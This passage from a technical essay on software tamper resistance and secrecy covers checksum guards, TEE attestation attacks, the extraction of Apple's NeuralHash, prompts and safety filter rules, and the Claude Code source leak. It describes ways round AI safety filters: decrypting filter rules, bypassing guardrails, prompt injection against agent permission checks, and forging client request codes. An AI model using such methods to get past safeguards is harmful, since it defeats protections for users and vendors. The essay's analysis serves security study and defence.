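The sample guard in the paper has no comparison that an attacker could reverse. It works on a register, r, that the program needs in order to find its data. If the correct checksum of the token check is 5,000, the guard does this:

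```
r = r − 5000
for each word w in the token check:
    r = r + w
```

If the code is intact, the additions cancel the subtraction and r returns to its old value. If a change raises the sum by 3, r ends up 3 too high, and the program will probably crash soon afterwards.

Three guards could protect the token check like this:

```
guard A: checksum the token check
guard B: checksum guard A
guard C: checksum guard B
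```

An attacker who changes only the token check triggers guard A. Removing A triggers B, and removing B triggers C. But no guard covers C, so the attacker can remove C, then B, then A, and finally change the token check. The program works normally after each step, which lets the attacker test every edit before making the next.

The vendor can close this gap by making guard A checksum guard C as well, so that the guards form a cycle and removing any one of them triggers another. The attacker then has to change all four pieces of code before any remaining guard runs. This is easy to do by editing the program file before starting it, so the main difficulty is finding every guard. Chang and Atallah recommend linking all of a program's guards this way, so that the effort of an attack grows in proportion to their number. A cycle is harder to build, because each guard's code contains a checksum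 that depends on the next guard's code. Chang and Atallah report solving this problem but omit the solution for lack of space.

Tests on three Windows programs measured how guards of about 75 bytes each affected file size and speed. The compression tool gzip had room for 25 guards without any increase in file size, and a video converter had room for 144. With 70 guards installed, a disassembler became 32% slower when each guard ran every time the program reached it, but only 5% slower when each ran once. A request handler could run guards once per request with little slowdown.

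Chang and Atallah did not measure how long the guards delayed an attacker. They were also affiliated with Arxan, a company that had licensed the technology.

Guards are easy to spot because few programs read their own code. In *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues describe an attack that finds checksum routines by tracking how information flows through a running program. Tools that insert guards automatically also tend to make them look alike, so *SIP Shaker* (2019) calls obfuscation a necessity for these guards. Vendors therefore need both techniques, because obfuscation hides the guards that detect changes to the obfuscated code.

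Checksums also miss changes to the program's running state. An attacker can pause the handler just after it compares the token, change the result from "no match" to "match" and let the handler continue. Checksums can detect ordinary breakpoints, which a debugger sets by overwriting an instruction, but not the processor's hardware breakpoints, which leave the code unchanged.

### Checking one copy and running another

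A checksum guard works only if the bytes it reads at an address are the bytes the processor executes there. In 2005, Wurster and colleagues published an attack in which someone who controls the operating system can make these bytes differ without having to find the guards.

Programs use virtual addresses, and the operating system decides which part of physical memory each one refers to. To save time, most processors store recent translations in two separate caches, one for instructions and one for data. A modified operating system can load different translations into the two caches, so that one virtual address leads to two places in memory:

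| Use of the token check's address | What is at that address |
|---|---|
| A guard reads it as data | The original comparison |
| The processor executes it | The reversed comparison |

The attacker keeps an untouched copy of the program for the guards to read but runs an altered copy. Every checksum is correct, so a cycle of guards gives no more protection than a single guard. Repair guards should fail too, because writing to memory is a data access, so the repair would go to the copy that never runs.

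The attack is also easy to repeat. On the UltraSparc processor, it required adding six instructions to one operating system routine, and the same modified system works against any program that checksums itself. Van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster (2005), in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance*, put the slowdown at less than 0.1%. In their first paper, they had found no practical version for PowerPC, AMD64 or ARM processors. The second describes one that should work on nearly all modern processors, although they had built only an UltraSparc version and a partial x86 version.

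An emulator can also separate the code that a program reads from the code that runs, but it makes the program much slower. Van Oorschot and colleagues point out that their attack, unlike emulation, works even on speed-sensitive programs. A request handler can tolerate a slow token check, so emulation may be enough to attack it.

The attacker needs full control of the operating system. The owner of an ordinary PC has it, but someone attacking an app on a locked phone would first have to break the phone's own protections.

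### Self-modifying code and checks on results

A program can modify its own code to detect whether an attacker has separated the copy that the guards read from the copy that the processor runs. It writes a new instruction over an old one and then runs the code at that location. If the copies are separate, the new instruction goes only into the copy that the guards read, so the processor runs the old instruction and the unexpected result exposes the attack.

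An attacker can respond by intercepting each write and applying it to both copies, but every interception takes time. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, use this delay as a second sign of tampering. Their checksum routine changes its own arithmetic, for example from addition to subtraction, depending on the result so far, and the program times the routine. On a laptop, an efficient version took about 0.18 milliseconds to check a 32.5-kilobyte program. Code that computed the same result without modifying itself took about 16 milliseconds, or about 90 times as long, so a time limit between the two would detect the slower code.

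Morse and Kozsik also give a computer-checked proof that altered code will eventually raise an alarm if eight assumptions hold, including that the program reads the same code it runs and that its clock is accurate. Someone who controls the operating system can break both of these, for instance by replaying clock readings from a run of the unaltered code. Morse and Kozsik therefore claim no guarantee against such an attacker unless the program has an outside clock. This gap is serious because the split-memory attack always involves control of the operating system. The alarm may also come after the altered code has run, by which time the handler could already have granted the operator tools.

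A server could supply the outside clock. If the clock has resolution r and its readings vary by j because of network delays, the program can detect any slowdown of at least

j + 2r

If r is 1 millisecond and j is 20 milliseconds, the smallest slowdown it can be sure to detect is 22 milliseconds. Imitating one check adds about 16 milliseconds, so it might go undetected, but imitating two in a row adds about 32, which is enough to detect. A handler that can reach a trusted server could let the server check the token instead, which would be safer and much simpler.

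Self-modifying code also depends on low-level details of each processor, and Jacob, Jakubowski and Venkatesan (2007), in *Towards integral binary execution*, doubted that it would be practical in the long run. They preferred to build on oblivious hashing, which Chen, Venkatesan and colleagues (2002) had proposed in *Oblivious hashing*. A program with oblivious hashing keeps a running hash of what it does, such as the values it computes and the branches it takes, and compares this with the hash of a correct run. Because the program never reads its own code, an attacker can't defeat the check by showing it a clean copy.

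The vendor has to know the correct hash in advance, which is a problem for input-handling code. According to *Practical Integrity Protection with Oblivious Hashing*, the original method cannot protect instructions that depend on unpredictable input. In the example handler, both tests depend on the request. The paper extends the method to code inside input-dependent branches, but it protects instructions that process input data with checksums, which are still vulnerable to the split-memory attack. The combined protection made programs that do little heavy computation 66% slower.

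Attackers may also find the hash checks and delete them. Jacob and colleagues make this harder by overlapping pieces of the program so that they share bytes. Deleting a check then damages the code that overlaps it. The technique needs variable-length instructions, such as those of x86 processors.

Checks like these can still delay an attacker, especially on a locked device or when the vendor combines several. But the vendor cannot trust the result of any of them if the attacker controls the machine's operating system.

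### From measurement to key

Secure hardware runs the check where the operating system can't alter it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and stops the operating system from reading or changing it. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the intended code (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). In remote attestation, a remote computer checks this statement.

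Suppose a vendor installs its model and the example handler in a customer's data centre. It ships them without K or the hidden instructions, which stay encrypted until the handler has shown that it is genuine:

1. The vendor computes a hash of the finished software, called its measurement, and stores it on its own server.
2. When the customer starts the software, the processor loads it into the TEE and measures what it has loaded.
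3. The handler creates a new pair of encryption keys inside the TEE. The vendor's server sends it a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The hardware produces a report containing the measurement, its own firmware version, the random number and a hash of the handler's public key. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The vendor's server checks the signature, the random number and the firmware version, and compares the measurement with the stored one.
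6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the secrets with the handler's public key. Only the handler inside the TEE has the private key that decrypts them.

If the customer reverses the token comparison before starting the software, the measurement changes and the server releases nothing. Having the operating system show a clean copy of the code would not hide the change, because the processor measures the code without relying on the operating system.

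Attestation identifies the code that started but doesn't show that the code is safe. If the handler's parser has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it with a malformed request after the server has released the secrets. The handler passes the hidden instructions to the model in readable form, so the model also has to run inside a TEE. For large models this usually means extending the protection to graphics processors, as Nvidia's Confidential Computing does.

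TEEs don't help much with software on ordinary laptops. Intel's consumer processors once included SGX, a TEE that could run a vendor's code, but newer ones don't. Intel's current technology, TDX, and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, are for servers.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers broke the protection of server TEEs with inexpensive hardware. Their attacks used an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. Two attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which extended such attacks to the DDR5 memory used with the newest TEEs.

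The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000. According to Schneier, the attack takes three minutes, but the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. A customer who owns the server can do this.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to how current TEEs encrypt memory. With the same key, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory traffic can't decrypt it directly but can see when a value repeats. If a cryptographic routine writes one of two values depending on each bit of a secret key, the pattern of repeats can reveal the key. Battering RAM instead makes several addresses refer to the same physical memory, which also lets the attacker extract secrets.

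TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. It also used extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's Confidential Computing, so that AI workloads could run without TEE protection while appearing to have it.

An attestation key is more valuable to an attacker than the contents of one TEE, because the attacker can use it to sign false reports. With the key, the customer in the example could run an altered handler on an unprotected machine, report the original handler's measurement, and receive the token and the hidden instructions from the vendor's server. The key from one compromised processor might be enough, unless the server accepts reports only from particular machines.

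SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither plans to issue mitigations. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside what these TEEs are designed to resist. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a fix requires changes to the encryption engine inside the processor, so a software update could not easily remove the cause. Intel's old consumer version of SGX resisted this type of attack because its encryption varied with every write.

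The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud provider that guards its buildings, because an outsider has little chance to install an interposer there. It is much less reassuring for the vendor in the example, whose likely attacker owns the building. If that vendor uses a TEE, the attacker also needs perhaps a thousand dollars of equipment and the skill to use it.

Not all attacks on attestation need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attacker first uses a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the chip's security processor, then exploits weak access controls to extract the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys. With that secret, the attacker can make an insecure machine appear fully updated.

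### Publishing the server's code

Apple uses attestation to protect users from the operator of a server, and publishes the server's software instead of hiding it. It introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The system runs on servers with Apple's own chips. In the data-centre example, the vendor demanded proof before it released a secret to the customer's machine. With Private Cloud Compute, the user's device demands proof before it releases a request to Apple's machines:

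1. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public log, which is built so that nobody can secretly change or remove an entry.
2. Each server accepts only software that Apple has signed, and its hardware signs a statement of what it is running.
3. The user's device checks the statement and confirms that the measurement is in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it.

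If Apple secretly installed a version that stored users' requests, that version's measurement would be missing from the log and devices would not send it any data. If Apple logged that version, outside researchers could find the change. To make this possible, Apple promised to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024 it released a tool for running the server software on a Mac and the source code of some components, and offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

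Most of the published software is compiled, so researchers have to inspect it with disassemblers and debuggers. Obfuscating it would defeat the purpose of publishing it, which is to let researchers confirm that it does what Apple claims.

This openness also helps attackers. If the example handler were part of the published software, anyone could read L and the filtering rules and search the parser for flaws before sending a request to a real server. The token could stay secret if the software stored only its digest, but the hidden instructions would be public unless Apple delivered them separately. Apple evidently accepts this exposure in return for public scrutiny, which fits Kerckhoffs's advice to keep only the keys secret.

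Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, since Apple designs the chips and certifies the keys that sign the statements. The 2025 attacks targeted Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, so they are not direct evidence about Apple's servers. As part of its defence against physical attacks, Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution, seals the server with a tamper switch, and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Users cannot repeat these inspections, so they depend on Apple and the observer it chose for this part of the assurance.

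## Apple's on-device input filters, 2021 to 2026

Private Cloud Compute, the server system that Apple opened to inspection, handles only some of the company's AI requests. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes how Apple gives tasks to a model on the user's device where possible. The filters for that model must also run on the device, where the owner can examine them. Apple is better placed than most vendors to protect them because it designs both the processor and the operating system. Outsiders still extracted an image-matching system in 2021, model instructions in 2024 and encrypted safety rules in 2025.

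### How NeuralHash works

In early August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos users upload to iCloud. Google and Microsoft check uploaded photos for this material on their own servers. Apple wanted the check to start on the phone, so that the company would learn nothing about a user's other photos.

The plan relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns an image into a 96-bit fingerprint. This fingerprint is a perceptual hash, which, unlike a cryptographic hash, should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the image.

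The notes by AsuharietYgvar (2021), in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, explain the calculation. The software shrinks the image to 360 by 360 pixels, and the network converts it into a list of 128 numbers, v. The software then multiplies v by a fixed matrix with 96 rows and keeps only the signs of the results:

bit i = 1 if r<sub>i</sub> · v ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here r<sub>i</sub> is row i of the matrix. Each row defines a plane through the space of possible lists, and bit i records which side of the plane v is on. A slight change to the image moves v slightly, which flips a bit only if v was already close to the plane for that bit.

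This smoothness also helps a forger. Someone who has the network can change an image a little at a time, keep the changes that bring its fingerprint closer to a chosen one, and repeat until the two fingerprints match.

### The extraction in August 2021

Outsiders had a working copy of NeuralHash about two weeks after the announcement:

- On 13 August, Apple published a threat model for the system, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported.
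- On 15 August, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar created a repository for an extracted copy of NeuralHash.
- On 17 or 18 August (accounts differ), the developer made the work public. According to the announcement, which iClarified's *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (2021) reproduces, NeuralHash had been on iPhones since at least iOS 14.3, "hidden under obfuscated class names". The developer had converted the network to ONNX, an open format for neural networks, and rebuilt the rest in Python.
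- Within hours, Cory Cornelius published a collision, which is a pair of different images with the same fingerprint.
- On 18 August, Apple replied that this was a generic version and not the final one, and that this part of the system was not supposed to be secret, according to Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*.
- On 19 August, Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, reported collisions between existing images in a large public collection.

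The obfuscation amounted to renaming, and the network's files were in an ordinary system folder on recent Macs, compressed but not encrypted.

The rebuilt version was also close to the original. For one sample image, its fingerprint differed from an M1 Mac's in 2 of the 96 bits, while an iPad's differed from the Mac's in 9. Small rounding differences between processors add up over the network's 200 or more layers. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, pointed out that Apple's system needed exact matches, so Apple would have to correct these differences or list every variant.

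Apple's reply was only partly convincing. Apple had written in its threat model that researchers could inspect NeuralHash in the signed operating system, and an earlier Educated Guesswork post had noted that Apple's promise of verifiability depended on whether someone could reverse-engineer it. But Apple had not published the algorithm's details, and disguised class names make inspection harder. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Motherboard that he expected the final version to have collisions too, unless Apple redesigned the hash.

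### What the collision threatened

A working copy of NeuralHash could help two kinds of attacker. The first shares illegal images and could alter an image until its fingerprint changes and the system misses it. Educated Guesswork found no clear countermeasure, but this attacker could already avoid the system by turning off iCloud Photos.

The more alarming possibility was that someone could send a victim harmless-looking images that match the list of illegal ones. Cornelius's collision did not achieve this, because he was free to choose both images. A forger has to match a fingerprint on Apple's list, and would then face several further checks, which Apple (2021) set out in the threat model:

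1. Apple includes a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organisations under different governments have submitted it. It then blinds the list, which means scrambling each entry with a secret key that only Apple holds.
2. For each photo that the user uploads, the phone produces an encrypted voucher. Nothing on the phone shows whether the photo matched.
3. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only after an account exceeds a threshold, initially 30 matches. Each voucher contains a reduced copy of the photo.
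4. The servers check these copies with a second, secret perceptual hash, which Apple chose to reject images that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash.
5. Human reviewers look at the copies before Apple reports anyone.

Blinding protects the list much better than hashing protects a list of banned words, because even someone with complete control of a phone running Apple's system could not tell from the phone whether a guess matched. Blinding also hides the fingerprints themselves, which matters because *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that a NeuralHash fingerprint contains some information about its image.

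The threshold guards mainly against accidental matches. When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with a CSAM database, it found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, at which a library of five million photos would produce five false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of that library reaching 30 is about 3 in 10<sup>14</sup>, which is below Apple's target of one in a trillion for wrongly flagging an account. This calculation doesn't apply to forgery, because someone who can forge one match can probably forge enough to reach the threshold.

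The security researcher Nicholas Weaver told Motherboard that forgers could only annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images. That seems broadly right, although Educated Guesswork raised some reservations. Anyone who has an image on the list can compute its fingerprint without Apple's key. It was also unclear whether images that fool NeuralHash would tend to fool the second hash, and a flood of forgeries could overwhelm the reviewers.

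Dwyer warned against a system whose safety depends on keeping the list and the server's model secret. The objection is stronger for the second hash than for the list, because the hash's design must itself stay secret, while a replaceable key protects the list. Apple could, however, change the second hash without updating any phones.

Apple's threat model described the second hash and its purpose five days before Schneier (2021) wrote, in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, that Apple never seemed to have considered the adversarial context of the whole system. His criticism is therefore too harsh.

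Keeping NeuralHash secret would not have prevented collisions. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several by hashing about 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) pictures of faces, without using any knowledge of the design. Finding a collision in an ideal 96-bit hash would require about 2<sup>48</sup> pictures. The collisions came from more than two billion possible pairs, so any particular pair is still very unlikely to collide. The method also doesn't produce a match for a chosen fingerprint, which a forger would need.

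Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, so nobody tested the server-side checks in real use. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and Apple has not disclosed what the software now does.

### Readable instructions in the 2024 beta

Apple released Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, to developers in late July 2024 in a test version of macOS 15.1. By 6 August, a Reddit user called devanxd2000 had found readable files that appeared to contain instructions to Apple's models.

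*macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) reproduced two of the prompts. One told the model to keep email replies within 50 words and not to hallucinate. The other, from a filter for image requests, told a model to label each request "Safe" or "Unsafe" and to list which of 12 categories, such as drugs, self-harm or weapons, any unsafe request violated.

These are the example handler's hidden instructions, stored without even simple encoding. Willison thought the image filter looked easy to trick, based on reading the instructions rather than testing the filter. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* questioned whether the files directly controlled what users saw. Readable instructions are an unreliable guide to how the finished filter behaves, because the model may have had further training and other code may check its answers.

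### Encrypted rules, published in 2025

Apple did encrypt another set of files, which contained safety rules for its generative models. A developer called BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies, current as of 28 June 2025.

SourcePulse's *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, a summary of the repository, lists three types of rule for the models' output, sorted by region and language. Judging by their names, "reject" rules block text that contains a listed phrase, "remove" rules delete the phrase, and "regexReject" rules block text that matches a pattern. One set of rules applies to a model for programming.

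Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, noticed many rules about death and others that enforced the correct capitalisation of Apple's brand names. One reader said the files he had seen did not appear to include "unalive", a common online substitute for "kill". Several called word lists pointless because people keep inventing substitutes. Another replied that a cheap padlock still deters many thieves. That argument is reasonable for accidental or casual misuse, but someone who has read the list can pick a word that isn't on it.

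BlueFalconHD did not have to break the encryption. A filter that uses encrypted rules has to do something like this:

```
rules = decrypt(rule file, key)
if text matches any of the rules:
    block or edit the text
```

Someone who controls the device can observe the key and the decrypted rules while this code runs, as with any encrypted string in a shipped program. BlueFalconHD obtained the key from Apple's filter while it was running, so a stronger cipher would have made no difference.

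Other designs would not have solved the problem either. Secure hardware could keep the key from being copied, but it would still have to give the filter readable rules unless it also did the matching. A different key for each device would not help once one person had published the rules. Blinding worked in the 2021 design because the phone did not need the result, but a text filter needs it immediately to block anything. Apple could keep the rules on a server, but it would have to send users' text there, and the filter would not work offline.

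An attacker may not need the filter rules. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* described in April 2026 how researchers got past the on-device model's filters with crafted inputs alone. After the bypass, Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

### Protected from changes but not from reading

Apple's device security prevents tampering much better than it hides a filter's contents. Each time an iPhone starts, it checks the seal on its copy of the operating system, so changes to system files do not survive a restart. The seal does not encrypt those files, and anyone can download the same operating system from Apple.

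*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted learned parameters in 368 of them. The exact number is uncertain because an automated tool identified many of the parameters from samples, some of which contained only a single repeated value.

The collection included models that sort incoming text messages. A readable settings file for the US English version gives 0.85 as the score at which the filter labels a message promotional. This score is Apple's equivalent of the limit L in the example handler.

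Agyemang and colleagues saw no check on the models' contents while the models were in use. On a virtual test phone with the seal disabled, changing 16 bytes of a model that helps choose suggestions reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs. Restarting the phone restored the original behaviour. An attacker on an ordinary locked iPhone would first have to defeat the seal, so the test doesn't show that an app or a text message could alter the models.

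They reported three other findings to Apple: a crash and two leaks of internal identifiers. Apple replied that none of them crossed a security boundary. They did not report the readable parameters, so Apple's reply does not show whether it considers those a problem.

### How long each layer lasted

| Concealment | What it hid | Time until outsiders published the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated class names | NeuralHash | About eight months after iOS 14.3, or two weeks after Apple announced its plan |
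| None, apart from an obscure folder | The 2024 instructions | About a week |
| Encryption with a key available on the device | The safety rules | At most about 11 months after the first beta |
| Blinding with a key that only Apple held | The list of known images | No known disclosure, but the plan never launched |
| Keeping the code on a server | The second image hash | No known disclosure, but the plan never launched |

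The eight months are a poor measure of how well the obfuscated names worked, because outsiders had little reason to look for NeuralHash before Apple announced the plan. Two weeks is a better estimate of how long the names delayed people once they were looking.

Encryption probably did more, since finding a key takes more skill than opening a folder. But 11 months is an upper limit, because Apple may have introduced the encrypted rules after the first beta, and BlueFalconHD may have spent only a few days on them. According to SourcePulse, the published method relies on details of macOS that an update could change. Such an update could force people to repeat part of the work, but the filter would still have to decrypt its rules on the device.

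## The Claude Code client and its leaked source

Apple's filters had to work offline, so everything they needed was on the device. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a model that runs on a server, and the user installs a client that handles the requests and responses. Unlike OpenAI with Codex CLI, Anthropic ships this client only in processed form. In March 2026 it published the original source by mistake, so outsiders can now compare the two versions to see what the processing had hidden and what it had left readable.

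### What the client does

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes how the client assembles the prompt for a request from 12 to 15 named sections. Some sections, such as the rules and the tool descriptions, stay the same from turn to turn, while the client recomputes others, such as the description of the user's system. The client has 43 tools but loads only some of them at first and lets the model search for the rest by keyword, which shortens the prompt by about 40%.

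When the model issues a tool call, the client checks permission in three layers. The first compares the call with fixed patterns, the second uses a language model to assess the risk, and the third prompts the user. Codex has similar layers and adds a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that restricts a command even if the other checks allow it.

Programmers call this surrounding software a harness. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, Nolan (2026) notes that at least some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model, which gives competitors a reason to study the harness.

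### Minified, not obfuscated

Until April 2026, users who installed Claude Code from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, received one large file called cli.js. Anthropic had minified it. Minification makes a program smaller by removing comments and spaces and shortening names. Here is the example handler's length check, with L set to 700, in three forms:

```
original:    if (request.length > 700) refuse("Too long")  // abuse limit
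minified:    if(a.length>700)b("Too long")
obfuscated:  if(a[d(0)]>(400^300)+2*(400&300))b(d(1))
```

The minified line still shows the limit and the message. In the obfuscated line, the function d decodes hidden strings, and the arithmetic is the disguised form of 700 shown in the section on obfuscating compilers.

In *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, Savchenko analysed the 13 MB file in the week of the leak. The code had short variable names and no spacing, but Savchenko found no encrypted strings, flattened control flow, junk code or tamper protection. A parser extracted 147,992 readable strings in 1.47 seconds, including the system prompts, the tool descriptions, the names of 504 environment variables and an access key for a monitoring service.

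Savchenko also gave the file to Claude and reports that it simply explained the code. This is an anecdote, not a test of accuracy, but it fits the earlier experiments in which renaming hardly slowed the better models. Savchenko sells an obfuscator and so has a commercial interest in saying that minification doesn't protect anything. However, anyone could download the file and check the claim about the strings.

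Others had read the client long before. In August 2025, the developer Zechner (2025) described a tool that records all traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers. The recordings contain the system prompts and tool definitions, so a user can read these without opening the program file. In a talk that September, *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself* (Zechner, 2025), he tidied cli.js with an ordinary formatting tool and used a short script to remove a check that stopped people from attaching a debugger. Either Anthropic had dropped that check by 2026 or Savchenko missed it. Zechner also published a site that compares the prompts of successive versions and shows, for instance, how Anthropic reworded its instructions about malicious code.

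### How the source got out

Anthropic released version 2.1.88 on 30 March 2026, according to *Inside Claude Code*, though other reports give the 31st. Early on 31 March, security researcher Chaofan Shou announced on X that the package included a source map.

A source map helps programmers debug minified code by linking each piece of it to the original. For the length check above, one entry might link the "a" in the minified line to the name "request" on line 12 of a file called handler.ts. A map can also include the complete text of the original files. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that the Claude Code map did, and that it was 59.8 MB. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) instead reports that the map linked to a ZIP archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone could download. Both accounts may be true. The leak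 exposed about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of the client's original code, written in TypeScript, an extended form of JavaScript.

InfoQ reports that the leak happened because Bun, the tool that bundles Claude Code, generates source maps by default, and nobody had excluded them from the package. One more line in the exclusion list would have prevented the leak, as would a trial run of npm's packaging command, which lists the files before anyone publishes them. Some people blamed a known bug in Bun, but Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affects a development server that Claude Code doesn't use.

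Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this, but the denial is not very reassuring because it implies that the normal safeguards let the file through. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

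### Takedowns and rewrites

Within hours, people had copied the code to many repositories on GitHub. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law, claiming that all or most copies of one repository infringed as much as the original, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one developer, Theo, lost a repository that contained no leaked code. The next day, Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except the original repository and 96 named copies. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the wider removals were "not intentional", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

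The notices did not remove rewrites in other programming languages. The best known, Claw-Code, had over 142,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) by 2 April. Savchenko describes a rewrite in Rust as "clean-room". In a clean-room rewrite, one group studies the original and writes a specification, and a second group builds the new program without seeing the original code. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) points out that Claw-Code doesn't meet this standard, since its documentation acknowledges direct study of the leaked code and mentions a comparison against a saved copy.

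Copyright protects the code Anthropic wrote but not its general design, such as how the client manages tools or memory. A competitor that learned from the leak how to organise an agent might therefore not be liable. It would also be hard to catch, like the algorithm thieves described in the 1997 taxonomy.

### What the leak added

| Material | Ordinary bundle | Leaked source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool descriptions | Readable | Readable |
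| Logic of released features | Complete, with shortened names | Complete, with original names |
| Programmers' comments | Removed | Included |
| Organisation | One file | About 1,900 named files |
| Unreleased features | Largely removed | Included |

Anthropic's build process sets the switches for many unfinished features to "false" and then deletes the code that can no longer run. No deobfuscator can recover deleted code, so this hid Anthropic's plans much better than minification hid anything else. The leak revealed KAIROS, a mode in which the agent would keep working in the background without waiting for a request, and ULTRAPLAN, which would send long planning tasks to a remote server.

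Tools also cannot reconstruct comments that record facts only Anthropic knew. According to one comment, repeated failures of a single function were wasting about 250,000 server calls a day.

The leak also drew attention to defences against copying. The client could ask the server to add fake tools to the prompt, so that a competitor training its own model on recorded traffic would be using false data. Kim (2026), in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, was among the first to describe these decoys. They probably work less well now, because a competitor that knows about them can look for and discard them.

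Another defence was meant to prove that requests came from the official client, because other programs had been using Claude subscriptions to reach Anthropic's Opus model without paying for each use. The client attached a short code calculated from the contents of each request, and the server could reject requests without a valid code. Less than a day after the leak, developers announced that they could produce valid codes.

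*Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* attributes this to the leak, but the evidence is mixed. The calculation ran in compiled code beneath the JavaScript, and the developer who announced the result said his group had extracted the method from the compiled program. The leaked source may only have shown them where to look. The scheme was weak in any case, because it used a fast checksum never designed for security, and every copy of a given version contained the same secret value.

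### The permission checks as a security boundary

Several commentators warned that the leak would help attackers. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who knows where the client applies its defences against prompt injection can bypass them more easily. Prompt injection means hiding instructions to the model in something it reads, such as a web page or a project file. Trend Micro also expects the source to help people find vulnerabilities.

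The usual reply is that vendors should assume outsiders will reverse-engineer any client, and that this one was readable even without the leak. Zechner's talk supports the second point. Six months before the leak, he showed the prompt that Claude Code uses to have a small model check whether a shell command hides a second command, including many of the prompt's worked examples.

Users control their own computers and can delete every permission check in the client, so Anthropic's servers can't rely on those checks, and the client isn't a security boundary against the user. But the checks mainly protect the user from the model's mistakes and from strangers who plant instructions in files. The client is a security boundary against these strangers, because they can't alter it on the victim's computer and have to get past the checks as they are. A private copy to practise on is therefore useful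 to them.

Secrecy is still a poor way to defend this boundary, since anyone can install the client. OpenAI publishes the equivalent code for Codex and relies partly on the operating system's sandbox, which is no weaker when people know how it works. Publication also helps honest users, who learned from the leaked code, for example, that Claude Code read at most 2,000 lines of a file at a time and cut off the rest without a warning.

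Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were offering fake "leaked Claude Code" downloads that installed password-stealing malware. This was the clearest harm that Trend Micro documented, and it did not depend on what the leaked code contained.

### How Anthropic has packaged the client since

In version 2.1.113, released on 17 April 2026, Anthropic replaced the JavaScript file in the npm package with a native program for each type of computer (Anthropic, *Changelog*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) said that its standalone installer already shipped this program, so the change may have had nothing to do with secrecy.

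The native program hides little of its code. Piebald-AI, which makes a tool for modifying Claude Code, describes it as the same minified JavaScript packed together with Bun. In July, bem (2026) measured a 236 MB copy and found that about 181 MB of it was the embedded application. Willison (2026) could still find readable text in his copy with a standard search command. An attacker now has to unpack the application first, but a tool in FreeBSD's software collection, originally written to inspect Claude Code, does this and then uses AI to suggest meaningful names.

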